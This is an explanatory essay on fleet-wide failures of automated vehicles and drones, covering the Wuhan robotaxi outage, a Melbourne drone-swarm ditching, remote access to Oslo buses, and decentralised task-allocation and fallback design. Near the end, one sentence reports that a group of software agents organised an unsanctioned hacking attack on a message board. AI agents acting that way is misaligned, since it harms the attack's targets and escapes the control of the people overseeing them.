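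FintecDaily relays the account of a passenger whose car stopped just after turning a corner. The passenger pressed the SOS button, reached a person within seconds, learned that the network had failed, and got out. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that the doors also opened on the elevated roads, but some people were afraid to step into fast traffic and called the police instead. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other drivers had run into the back of some of the robotaxis.

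In a video cited by The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said that 100 or more cars had stopped. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives 80 to 100. The size of the fleet is less certain. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* gives more than 1,000 cars in the city, while 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gives about 400. On these figures, between a tenth and a quarter of the fleet stopped in traffic. The fault may have reached more cars than that, because police would not have received reports of cars that failed in a depot.

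### The missing explanation

Early on 1 April, the Wuhan traffic police said that a preliminary investigation pointed to a "system failure", a phrase that could describe almost any fault in a driverless car, and that they were still looking for the exact cause. The next day an official at the city's transport bureau said that the authorities would publish their findings. By late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), although regulators had finished an industry-wide safety review and resumed issuing permits. In early September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still said nothing publicly about the cause. The company's only known explanations are those its helpline staff and the recorded voice gave passengers that night.

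Three Chinese outlets nevertheless report a cloud failure as fact. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) attributes the outage to a cloud system fault, and 数智研究社 states that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and stopped where they were as a precaution. FintecDaily complains that Baidu has not disclosed the cause of the "large-scale cloud failure", taking for granted that the cloud failed. None of the three cites an official source for the cloud failure, so it remains unconfirmed.

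It is still a reasonable guess. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped together, the fault was more likely in their communication with Baidu's back-end system than in the driving software. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓* reports that unnamed industry insiders suggested the cars had run a safety self-check and stopped on purpose. Both explanations could be right, since a lost connection might well trigger such a check.

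The passengers' accounts fit this theory but don't prove it. After nearly two hours, Lu's car drove itself to the side of the road, so its motor, sensors and driving software must have been working by then. It may have been waiting for a connection that came back, or staff may equally have cleared an onboard fault remotely. The whole mobile network is unlikely to have failed, because people were calling the police and posting videos throughout. The accounts mention no stalled cars in Baidu's other cities, which suggests a problem specific to Wuhan, or to some of the cars there, rather than a fault in every Apollo Go car in China.

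Zhu thought the cars should have pulled over to the roadside when they could not continue. On 16 June, Chinese officials completed the final draft of a mandatory national standard that would require something close to that. If communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, the car would have to respond safely using its own systems, according to 王 (2026) in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*. The industry ministry had already released an earlier draft for comment in February, so the requirement is not evidence of what the investigators found in Wuhan.

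Apollo Go returned to three districts, mostly on the outskirts, in August. Under its new user terms, a customer who orders a ride accepts four known risks: network faults, communication failures, hacking and power failures, all of which can affect a whole fleet.

### Once in 27 years

Reliability engineers can use the simple beta-factor model to reason about shared faults. It attributes a fraction β (beta) of a machine's failure probability to faults that hit every machine at once, and the rest to faults that each machine has on its own. The numbers below are made up to show the arithmetic.

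In an example fleet of 1,000 cars, each car fails on one day in 1,000 (p = 0.001), and a tenth of that probability comes from a shared fault (β = 0.1). The shared fault has a daily probability of β × p = 0.0001, so the whole fleet fails about once every 10,000 days, or 27 years. The cars' own faults have a probability of 0.0009 per car per day, so they stop 0.9 cars a day on average. The operator could therefore see about one car break down on a typical day for decades before the shared fault stops all 1,000 at once.

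This risk is almost invisible in an average. Spread over 10,000 days, the one fleet-wide failure adds 0.1 cars a day, which brings the average to exactly one. A fleet with no shared faults and the same p also averages one a day, but in that fleet even ten failures on the same day would happen only once in 25,000 years. A regulator who compared only the two averages could not tell the fleets apart. The average gives 1,000 breakdowns on 1,000 different days the same weight as 1,000 on one evening, although a city that can tow one car a day indefinitely cannot tow 1,000 before midnight.

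A clean record also gives little reassurance. The fleet with the shared fault has about a 96 percent chance of avoiding a fleet-wide failure in any given year, and a five in six chance of avoiding one for five years.

The average number of breakdowns can fall while the risk of the whole fleet failing at once stays the same. If engineers remove nine tenths of the faults that affect cars individually, breakdowns fall from 1 a day to 0.19, a cut of 81 percent, but the whole fleet still fails once in 27 years.

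If each fleet fails as a whole once in 27 years, and there are fifty such fleets in the world, one of them fails about every 200 days. This assumes that the fleets share nothing that could make them fail together, which becomes less plausible as a few companies spread to many cities. If all fifty ran the same software and the fault were in that software, failures would again come once in 27 years, but 50,000 cars would stop together. The average number of breakdowns would again be the same.

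The model is crude because it assumes a shared fault affects the whole fleet or none of it, whereas in Wuhan most of the fleet may have kept running. It also assumes every day is equally risky, though the risk is presumably higher than usual the day after a software update or on the day of an earthquake.

Still, average injury rates don't capture failures like Baidu's outage. Baidu's cars had driven more than 190 million kilometres with no safety driver aboard, according to Singh, and the outage adds nothing to a count of injuries per kilometre because it injured nobody. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, said that driverless cars may be safer than human drivers on average and still "go wrong in completely new ways". One signalling fault can stop every train on a metro line, so The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic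 in Wuhan* (2026), which quotes him, exaggerates when it claims that such failures have no counterpart in conventional transport. It is new, though, that one fault can stop a fleet of cars on streets that everyone else is also using.

### Five hundred drones in the same wind

A drone show in Melbourne is a far better documented case of a shared failure. On the evening of 14 July 2023, the Australian Traffic Network launched 500 small drones for a light display over Victoria Harbour, and 427 of them ended up in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the country's accident investigator, spent two years on the case and published a timeline accurate to the second. Most of what follows comes from the ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025).

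Each drone followed its own list of timed waypoints, at times about 1.5 metres from its neighbours, and had no sensors for avoiding them. To fly that precisely, the drones needed satellite positions accurate to centimetres, so they all relied on corrections from one ground station. They also shared a Wi-Fi network, a control laptop and a wind limit of 8 metres per second. The positioning appears to have worked, but the wind was above the limit soon after launch and more than twice the limit over the harbour.

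The pilot gave the launch command at 6:30:15 p.m. Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, the laptop showed 45 out of position, and over the next half minute another 78 joined them. At 6:31:11 the swarm set off for the show area anyway, as programmed. At 6:31:43 the pilot ordered the drones to hold position, but had not selected any drones to receive the order. A second attempt five seconds later reached every drone still connected, but the wind was too strong for them to hold position. Some collided. Between 6:32:30 and 6:32:50 the laptop lost contact with almost 400 drones, and most went down into the harbour.

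Some of the emergency procedures suited a single drone better than a swarm of several hundred. A drone can fly back to its launch point on command, but the manufacturer's drones could not detect each other, so recalling the whole swarm would probably have caused more collisions. A drone that strayed outside the permitted area and failed to return switched off its motors, which is sensible for one drone over water. The pilot had never seen more than one autopilot failure at a time and now faced up to ten.

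The drones in a swarm also share a pilot. The control software the company received in April displayed the wind speed in a corner of the screen but sounded no alarm, and neither the pilot nor the copilot knew the display was there. The pilot had taken readings at ground level, the last of them 14 knots against a limit of 15.6, and remarked that nobody had measured the gusts at show height, but nobody then did so. The ATSB also found a heavy workload and probable pressure to go ahead with the show. One person's gap in knowledge put all 500 drones at risk, whereas 500 separate pilots would be very unlikely to all miss the same wind reading.

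The company now sends up individual drones to measure the wind before launching the full swarm of 500. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer, Damoda, add a wind alarm, which Damoda said was technically possible and under consideration. Swarms have continued to fail, including at a show over Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026, where 89 drones were lost after hitting the water or the ground. The ATSB has opened an investigation into those losses (ATSB, 2026).

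### A manufacturer's access to its buses

Oslo's public transport operator, Ruter, looked for a shared weakness before anything had gone wrong. It examined the connections of two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signal could interfere. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL, according to EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025). Both buses have drivers, but a driver can do little if the bus will not move.

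Ruter found that Yutong had remote access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, and that this access extended to the battery and power system. In theory, the manufacturer could use it to stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter did not claim that Yutong had ever done so or meant to. Newsday opens its report by stating without qualification that the manufacturer could turn the buses off, and quotes Ruter's "in theory" only in the next paragraph. *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses* (electrive, 2025) explains that the systems were not well concealed, and that this counts against a deliberate hidden switch.

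Yutong replied that remote control of its buses was technically impossible. It said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval and that they affect comfort, the driver's display and diagnostics but not the systems that control the vehicle, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The two companies may partly be talking about different things, since a manufacturer that cannot steer a bus remotely might still be able to disable it, and Ruter had described only disabling. But Ruter's finding about the power system conflicts with Yutong's account of what its updates can affect, and it is unclear from the published statements which is right.

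A botched update from Yutong could disable as many buses as a hostile command, so a common-cause failure does not require bad intent. Norway has around 850 Yutong buses, according to EVMagz. If the operator has to approve each update, it can try the update on one bus first. This protects the rest only if the manufacturer cannot bypass the approval.

Ruter plans stricter security requirements. It can disconnect the Yutong buses from the outside fairly easily because their critical systems have only one point of access. The VDL bus had no such connection, so its manufacturer could not disable it or repair its software over the air.

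## How vehicles can follow a plan that no person issued

Automated vehicles that move together are often following a plan that people made. The show drones in Melbourne set off together for the harbour because each carried a list of waypoints that people had prepared. But vehicles can also coordinate when nobody has drawn up, or even seen, the plan they carry out, so an onlooker who sees several hundred driverless vehicles leave a flooded district by the same road may be wrong to assume that somebody ordered it.

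There are four ways vehicles can follow a plan that no person issued. A central program may work out the plan under an instruction that someone gave it long before. The vehicles may negotiate who does what. Each vehicle may follow a simple rule about its neighbours, and a pattern forms as a result. Or the systems of separate companies may react to one another. People have decided something in all four cases, but how much of the plan was still open when a person last made a decision varies.

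### A central program with a standing instruction

Robotaxi fleets already follow plans that no person issued, even on an ordinary day. *The Robotaxi Placement Problem* (2026) describes them as "fully centrally controlled" and contrasts them with human taxi drivers, who each choose where to cruise or park. A program, rather than an employee, decides where each idle robotaxi waits, and it spreads the cars over the city to keep the next passengers' expected wait short.

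The human decisions come earlier. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026), which uses street and travel data from Manhattan, lists some of them: which streets the service covers, how much vehicle time to pay for, and what level of risk and service is acceptable on a route. It then offers an algorithm that makes the first two decisions, so an operator who used it would set only the limits on risk and service.

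In a drone fleet, much of the human decision can consist of setting a few numbers. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026) defines the dispatcher's task as minimising a weighted sum of mission time, energy, delay, risk, communication cost and loss of privacy, minus a weighted term for service quality. In a made-up example, a drone can fly over a school in 6 minutes at a risk of 2, or along the river in 9 minutes at a risk of 1. If time has a weight of 1 and risk a weight of 2, the school route scores 6 + 4 = 10 and the river route 9 + 2 = 11, so the drone flies over the school. If someone raises the weight of risk to 4, the scores become 14 and 13, and the drone follows the river even though that person may never have looked at a map.

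A standing instruction for a flood could work in the same way. In spring, a manager at a bus company approves a rule that a program will send buses to the pick-up points in the shortest total time once the city's flood alert reaches a certain level. When a flood comes in November, the program produces a plan within seconds. The manager has never seen this plan, but she authorised it and therefore issued it. Only one calculation separates her decision from the buses' movements, and she could have tested that calculation on a few imaginary floods before she approved the rule.

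### Bargaining among the vehicles

Vehicles can also divide up tasks by holding an auction, which involves no intermediary (*Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation*, 2024). *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents the best-known pair of algorithms for this. The consensus-based auction algorithm gives each vehicle one task, and the consensus-based bundle algorithm gives each vehicle an ordered list. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) still treats the bundle algorithm as a standard baseline.

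Every vehicle keeps a table of the best bid it has made or received for each task, with the name of the bidder. In the auction phase, its software calculates a bid for each task, rules out tasks that already have a better bid from another vehicle, and claims the remaining task for which its own bid is best. In the consensus phase, vehicles within radio range exchange the entries that have changed. A better bid replaces a worse one, and a fixed rule breaks ties. Vehicles also relay entries from others, so a bid can cross the city in several hops. An outbid vehicle gives up the task and bids again in the next round. The rounds continue until the tables stop changing.

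Suppose a river floods part of a city at night and the bus company's operations centre has no power. Three driverless buses are nearby, and people are waiting at three points. Each bus can make one trip. The table gives the driving times in minutes.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus A | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Bus B | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Bus C | 6 | 3 | 7 |

Each bus bids its driving time, and the lowest bid wins. (In the published algorithm the highest score wins, which is equivalent once the sign is reversed.) In the first round, A and B both claim point 1, with bids of 4 and 5, and C claims point 2 with a bid of 3. After the exchange, B's table shows that A has the lower bid for point 1, so B gives up that point. In the second round, B cannot beat C's 3 minutes for point 2 and takes point 3 at 8 minutes. Nothing changes after that. Someone with the whole table who always took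 the lowest remaining bid would also send C to point 2, A to point 1 and B to point 3.

The buses drive for 15 minutes in total, the lowest of the six possible assignments, but the people at point 3 wait 8 minutes. If A went to point 1, B to point 2 and C to point 3, nobody would wait longer than 7 minutes, although the total would rise to 18. An engineer whose main concern was the longest wait would have written a different rule. Whoever chose driving time as the bid, perhaps with weekday passengers in mind, also made a choice about who waits longest in a flood.

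The bundle algorithm extends this to several trips. Suppose A has claimed point 1 at 4 minutes and then a fourth point at 10 minutes. If another bus outbids A for point 1, A must give up the fourth point too, because its 10-minute bid included the stop at point 1. Without that stop, A could reach the fourth point in 7 minutes, so it bids again with that time.

Choi and colleagues proved that both algorithms produce an assignment without conflicts, and that there is a limit to how poor it can be. The proofs assume, roughly, that taking on one task never makes another more attractive. Buses can easily break that assumption, since a bus that has reached point 1 can collect the people on the next corner with little extra driving. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* argues against treating tasks as independent and has robots bid for groups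 of neighbouring tasks.

### One bus loses contact

Now suppose A's radio fails before the first exchange. A has no competing bids in its table, so it drives to point 1, its nearest. B and C can still exchange bids, and C takes point 2 as before. B has no record of A's 4-minute bid, so its own 5-minute bid is the best it has for point 1, and it goes there too. Two buses arrive at point 1 and none at point 3, even though each bus followed its rule correctly.

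This is consistent with the proofs, because the vehicles have to exchange bids and A has no link to anyone. The algorithms do tolerate links that come and go, and vehicles with different information. If A's map shows a bridge as open and B's shows it as closed, the two can still agree on who goes where, although the division may be poor. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the general danger that vehicles with limited communication can choose conflicting tasks because each finds the best answer for a different set of facts.

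The timing of the failure also matters. If A's claim had reached B before the radio failed, B would have kept it in its table and gone to point 3, and all three groups would have had a bus. But if A then stalled in deep water, the other buses would still leave point 1 to A, and no bus would come. The implementation in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) has release messages that clear outdated claims, but a bus with no radio cannot send one. An engineer could make claims expire after two minutes of silence. Another bus would then go to point 1, which would help if A had stalled but would be unnecessary if A had only lost its antenna. Somebody has to choose between these errors before knowing which kind of failure will occur.

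In an auction, people therefore set the rules for bidding, breaking ties and handling silence. These decisions shape the plan less directly than in the central case, because what the buses do depends on which messages get through as well as on the flood. A manager could run test auctions before approving the system, but she could hardly try every pattern of broken links.

### Local rules that produce a pattern

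An auction at least leaves a table of who goes where. Vehicles can coordinate with less. In Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, a consensus algorithm is a rule for what each member of a network exchanges with its neighbours, so that all of them end up agreeing on some quantity. In average consensus, every member repeatedly moves its own value a little towards those of its neighbours:

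new value = own value + ε × (sum of the neighbours' differences from it)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the size of the step and must be small enough that the values do not overshoot.

Suppose the three buses have collected their passengers and drive out of the flooded district in a line, with A at 30 km/h, B at 36 and C at 45. A and C are each in radio contact only with B, and ε is one third. After one exchange, A's speed is 30 + 6/3 = 32, B's is 36 + (−6 + 9)/3 = 37, and C's is 45 − 9/3 = 42. From then on, B stays at 37, and A and C each close a third of their remaining gap to 37 at every exchange. After ten exchanges, all three are within 0.2 km/h of 37, the average of their starting speeds. No bus started at 37, and no person or program chose that speed for the convoy.

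The method also works in very large networks. Olfati-Saber and colleagues give the example of a network with a million members, each in contact with only six others, that can find its overall average this way. They also link the rule to flocking, in which each vehicle matches the velocity of nearby vehicles and avoids obstacles.

If the link between A and B breaks at the start, A stays at 30 while B and C settle at 40.5, since the speeds in two disconnected parts of a network can match only by chance. A single faulty vehicle has a stronger effect. If a fault keeps C at 45 and C keeps sending that figure, A and B will also end up at 45. An observer might think that C was leading the convoy, or that someone was steering it, when its speed was just stuck.

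An engineer chose the rule, the value of ε and the quantity to average. The rest of the convoy's behaviour depends on the starting speeds and on which buses are in range of each other. Each bus stores only its own current number, and no table holds the whole plan.

### Separate companies' systems

When two companies run fleets in the same streets, their systems can affect each other even though nobody designed them to work together. Suppose each company's program checks every five minutes which of two roads out of a flooded area is emptier and sends its next cars that way. Both programs find the river road empty and send their cars there. Five minutes later the river road is jammed, so both switch to the hill road. Each company's choice would have been sensible if the other had chosen differently. Seen from a helicopter, the traffic seems to follow a strange plan for using the roads in turn.

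Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call this kind of failure miscoordination, meaning that agents share a clear objective but fail to align their behaviour to reach it. They separate cases where all agents act for one principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts) from cases with several principals whose goals are close enough to count as the same. Buses A and B had one principal and failed for lack of a radio link. The two robotaxi programs have two principals and may never have had a link. A simple remedy is for one side to announce its choice and the other to adapt, and neither side loses anything by this when both want the same result. Competing companies might still hesitate to send each other live fleet data.

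The researchers tested such a clash with language models. One model described a driving scene from images, and two versions of GPT-3.5, an older model, chose what to do. The researchers had trained one version to follow the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other to pull over to the left, a convention they describe as Indian. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training.

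The result is little help in estimating how often real vehicles would block an ambulance, because the researchers had trained the conflict into the models, which are several generations old and controlled no vehicles. American and Indian cars also rarely share a road. But as with the two buses at point 1, each system correctly followed its own convention and the road stayed blocked. Robotaxi companies in the same city could plausibly have different private conventions, for instance about how long to wait at a dark traffic light. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other, but to remain a problem where decisions must be made in a split second or communication takes too many resources.

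Each company made decisions about its own cars that one of its managers could explain. Neither company chose the alternation between the two roads, which results from the two sets of decisions together.

### An unknown issuer or none at all

Suppose the flooded city also has an unattended metro and a rescue service with drones. The metro's software takes passengers to the station beside the least crowded pick-up point, a rule its managers approved for football matches. Point 3 is almost empty, so the trains bring 400 people there, although it is the furthest from all three buses. The drones are programmed to light up the largest crowd they find, so they gather over point 3, and the light attracts more people on foot. When the power returns at the town hall, most of the district is standing at point 3, while two of the three buses are at point 1.

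The story is invented, and no city has recorded anything like it. A survivor would probably say, "They sent us to point 3," and a journalist would ask who "they" were. There are two quite different reasons why nobody might be able to answer.

In one version, an official in the emergency office ordered all three systems to bring people to point 3. The plan has an issuer, but nobody can identify her because she used a shared account and the flood destroyed the server that held the records. In the other version, events happened as told, with three rules running side by side. The plan has no issuer, because none of the engineers who wrote the rules or the managers who approved them decided that the district should gather at point 3, and nobody authorised it.

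An investigator with a complete record of every message, file and conversation would find the official's name in the first version. In the second, the investigator would find dozens of names, each attached to one rule and none to the plan. Better logs would therefore solve the first problem but not the second. Someone could have prevented the second only by examining how the three systems behave together and either approving or forbidding that behavior.

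Waymo's order to withdraw its cars during the San Francisco blackout is a mild real example of an instruction whose issuer is not publicly known. A manager presumably gave or approved it.

A plan with no issuer at all is harder to find, partly because whether a plan has an issuer depends so much on what counts as authorising it. On a very broad reading, anyone who approves a procedure authorises everything it produces. The city official who permitted the buses, metro and drones to run during floods would then have issued the gathering at point 3, and hardly any plan would lack an issuer. On a very narrow reading, a person must have approved the particular movements. Even an ordinary robotaxi ride would then have no issuer, because no human picked the car, and the term would no longer be useful.

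A sensible reading lies between these and depends on what the person could foresee. If the official had run all three systems together in a drill, watched a crowd form at point 3 and signed the approval anyway, she would be the issuer even if she was asleep during the flood. If she approved each system separately and had no reason to think they would affect each other, it would be hard to argue that she authorised the result. Many real approvals would fall in between, and people will disagree about them. Formal analyses of group decisions address the separate question of whether anyone is to blame for a plan that no one issued.

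On this reading, the number of organisations involved matters more than the algorithm. A bus company that approves an auction for use in evacuations knows what sort of plan it will produce, and the company is the issuer of the plan the buses agree on, even though no employee chose the destinations. The company is less clearly the issuer if it approved the auction only for weekday passengers and a flood sensor later triggered it. When two companies are involved, or a metro, a bus company and a rescue service, there may be nobody who approved the combined system.

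### One person and a hundred robots

Field trials show that a swarm of vehicles can carry out one person's decision. From 2017 to 2021, the American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called OFFSET, in which teams sent swarms of flying and driving robots into mock towns. The sixth and last field experiment took place at Fort Campbell in Tennessee, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021).

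Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, examined the open question of whether one person can supervise a mixed swarm of 100 robots. Julie Adams, a computer scientist, says one person can, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. Her project deployed up to 250 vehicles at once, and more than 100 in the final exercise. The swarm commander chose a "play", a prepared manoeuvre, and could make small adjustments to it, much as a quarterback does in American football. The commander did not drive any of the vehicles.

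Every ten minutes, the researchers asked the commanders about their workload, stress and fatigue. In the final exercise, the researchers also used body sensors to estimate workload. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commanders completed their missions. A few minutes of overload may be harmless in an exercise that lasts for days, but in the flood, bus C needs only three minutes to reach the people at point 2.

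"One person" also needs qualification. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of a swarm system built for the same programme, describes five human roles. The commander sets the objectives and turns them into a mission plan but does not command the swarm directly. The other roles are a swarm operator, an engineer who looks after the swarm's health, a field operations officer, and support staff who deploy and maintain the machines. A city with one trained commander but no field crew would be much worse off.

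The trials support the claim that one decision can set a hundred vehicles moving in ways the decision-maker never specifies. They don't show that vehicles can follow a plan no person issued, because the commander issued the plan by picking the play. They also don't show that a robotaxi company could manage with fewer remote assistants. Waymo's assistants each cover fewer vehicles than the swarm commander did, but they respond to requests from individual cars. A commander who had to do that for 100 robots would soon have a queue of requests too.

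### Language models as dispatchers

Engineers now propose to put language models between the person who gives an instruction and the program that carries it out. In the systems that Han and colleagues survey, a model can turn an ordinary sentence into tasks, limits and preferences, which a conventional program then uses to calculate routes. If an official types "get everyone out of the low streets", she has set the aim, but the model's output determines which streets count as low. Anyone who reads the finished plan may have trouble telling which parts she decided and which came from the model.

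The survey also covers drones that each run their own model. Such a drone could explain its bid in words (low battery, short distance, high risk) or send its neighbours a brief message that a road is blocked, which takes far less bandwidth than video. But the survey recommends that the auction or consensus protocol still make the final decision about which drone gets a task. Language may help with negotiation and with finding out what went wrong, but agreement and deadlines need explicit rules. An algorithm like the one from 2009 would then still decide which drone goes where, and engineers could still prove things about it.

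*DispatchMAS* (2025) uses two language-model agents, a caller and a dispatcher, to simulate American 911 calls. The designers gave both agents a national training curriculum for medical dispatchers and calibrated them with transcripts of real calls. The system simulates only the conversation at the start of a dispatch and sends no ambulances, so it offers no evidence yet about how a model would direct a fleet.

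Software agents, at least, have coordinated without being told to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a group of them that organised a hacking attack on a message board nobody had sanctioned.

### Fleets in service have a dispatcher

The best reason to doubt that plans no person issued matter in practice is that robotaxi companies dispatch their cars centrally. If *The Robotaxi Placement Problem* is right that these fleets are fully centrally controlled, a company chose each fleet's objective, approved its program and can change both. In the San Francisco blackout, for example, Waymo had written the rule that left its cars waiting. Hammond and colleagues concede that groups of advanced AI agents are still rare and that most existing groups work under tight control, in places such as automated warehouses. Auctions between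 vehicles appear mostly in research papers and trials.

It seems right to doubt that a single fleet could follow a plan that no person issued. Even if the control centre fails and each car falls back on its own software, the company wrote that software, and someone there approved what the car does on its own. A company might claim that its cars had "organised themselves" to avoid blame, and a court or a city should be slow to accept that.

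Even with central dispatch, however, it can still be hard to find who issued an order, as the order to withdraw the cars in San Francisco shows. Each company also dispatches only its own vehicles, so no single dispatcher controls all the cars when several fleets share the same streets. Tesla and Waymo, for example, both run robotaxis in Texas. If their systems reacted to each other during a flood by sending cars onto the same road and jamming it, each company could name the person who approved its own cars' movements, but no one would have approved the combined result.

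## What a vehicle does when it loses its operator

When a vehicle loses contact with its operator, it carries out a fallback, a response that engineers chose months or years earlier. A driverless car's software can keep driving for a while without a connection, and Brettin and colleagues note that problems start only when the car needs advice and can't get it. But the operator can't recall the car while the connection is down, and Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, include a long break in the radio link among nearly 30 reasons for a car to end its trip.

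Ending the trip usually means stopping, on the assumption that a stationary vehicle does no harm. That is mostly true on an ordinary day but much less so in an emergency.

### Minimal risk can still be too much risk

A minimal risk condition is the stable stop that ends a trip the car can't continue. In SAE International's standard, its aim is to reduce the risk of a crash. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that gets the vehicle there, such as slowing down, changing lanes and stopping at the kerb. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, describes the aim more broadly, as reducing the risk of "a collision or other loss". A car parked across the exit of a fire station may be very unlikely to cause a crash, so it fits SAE's wording well enough. But if it delays a fire engine and a house burns down as a result, only BSI's wording leaves room to count that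 loss.

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk, meaning that the risk stays below some accepted threshold. This is stricter than a minimal risk condition, which is whatever state the car's safety mechanisms bring it to. That state may be the best available and still be too risky to count as safe.

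Suppose a car on a motorway loses several sensors and can't find the hard shoulder. Suppose also, for illustration, that driving on carries a 1 in 100 chance of a serious crash and stopping in the lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance. The car stops because that is less risky. If people accept no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance, the car has reached a minimal risk condition but not a safe state. A draft of ISO 21448 equated the two, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes them. The distinction seems right, since without it any stop the car was capable of would count as safe.

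Brettin and colleagues add that a car that brakes without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if everything turns out fine, because it can't minimise a risk without estimating it.

### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers also classify systems by how well they work after a fault. Stolte and colleagues use the example of a steer-by-wire car, in which two electric motors turn the wheels on a computer's command, with no mechanical link to a steering wheel. If motor A develops a fault, its protection cuts its torque to zero so that it can't work against motor B. Motor A is then fail-safe, meaning that it has stopped doing its job and is in a condition that does no harm.

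If motor B can supply all 10 units alone, the steering as a whole is fail-operational, because it works as well as before. If motor B can supply only 7 units, but that is enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded, because it still works but with less force. The limp-home mode of a petrol engine is a more familiar example of fail-degraded design. It lets a driver finish the trip at reduced speed.

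The paper expresses this as a value o(f) for each combination of faults f. The value is 1 if the system is safe and working, 0 if it is safe but not working, and −1 if it is not safe (fail-unsafe). Fail-operational and fail-degraded systems both score 1, but only a fail-operational system still performs at the normal level.

The same fault can therefore get different labels depending on where one draws the boundary of the system. A motor that stops producing torque is fail-safe, while the steering system that contains it may be fail-operational. Similarly, a car that stops in its lane may be fail-safe even if it blocks traffic on the street. Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that whether a stop is safe depends on neighbouring systems, including other road users who have to adapt to it.

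The label "fail-safe" also applies only to particular faults. Carmakers commonly assume that only one fault occurs at a time. A car with 20 possible faults has 190 possible pairs and more than a million combinations, and nobody tests them all. An earthquake can easily cause several faults at once, such as a dead network, dust on the cameras and a road that no longer matches the map. An operator that calls its cars "fail-safe" should be able to specify which combinations of faults the label covers.

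### How trains, drones and cars fall back

Railways have the oldest answer, which is to stop the vehicle. A metro train needs permission, called a movement authority, for each stretch of track. On a modern automated line, central computers renew this authority continuously by radio, and the train brakes within seconds if the messages stop. Stopping is usually harmless here because the same signalling gives the train behind no authority to enter the occupied stretch.

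Railways make an exception for fire. A metro train that catches fire in a tunnel normally carries on to the next station, where passengers can get off onto a platform and firefighters can reach them. For the same reason, pulling the emergency handle on many metros doesn't stop the train between stations. In Baku in 1995, a burning train stopped in the tunnel, and nearly 300 people died. But continuing to the next station can also be dangerous if the fire is there. In Daegu in 2003, a second train pulled into a station where another was already on fire, and most of the 192 people who died were aboard the second train.

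The two railway rules can also conflict. If a fire burns through the signalling cables, the train loses its movement authority and brakes, which is normally the right response but here leaves it in the tunnel. A driver with permission from the control centre can move the train on by sight, but an unattended train has no driver to do this.

A drone can't stop in the same way, because staying in the air uses up its battery. When it loses its link, it usually flies home, loiters (hovers or circles while the link may come back) or lands. Loitering uses energy that the drone may need to fly home. For example, a drone 8 kilometres from base that flies at 60 km/h and has 14 minutes of battery left needs 8 minutes to get home, so it can loiter for at most 6, and for less if there is a headwind. If it loiters longer, it can't reach base and has to come down wherever it is. Landing at once saves the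 battery but is safe only if nobody is underneath. A return flight that suits one drone can cause collisions when hundreds attempt it together, as the Melbourne light show demonstrated.

Cars either pull over or stop in their lane. Stopping in lane is simpler, because the car needs no gap in the next lane and no free space at the kerb, but traffic behind may hit it. In an earlier simulation by several of the Brettin paper's researchers, a remotely driven car lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with a human driver following. The researchers judged the manoeuvre unsafe because a rear-end collision was likely even when the car braked no harder than a person would.

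### When standing still does harm

Automated road vehicles fall back on stopping, as trains do, but without the signalling that protects a stopped train. Stopping is harmless only if the people inside are no worse off than they would be on the move and everyone else can get past. In a flood or wildfire, stopping can leave passengers in danger, and a stopped car can block an ambulance. The number of stopped cars also matters, because traffic can get around one on a wide street but not around five side by side.

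Kröger and Brettin cite a proposal to judge a minimal risk condition by how often cars end up in one, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves it. An emergency worsens all three, because more cars stop, the roads around them fill, and a recovery crew that usually arrives in twenty minutes may have sixty other cars to reach first.

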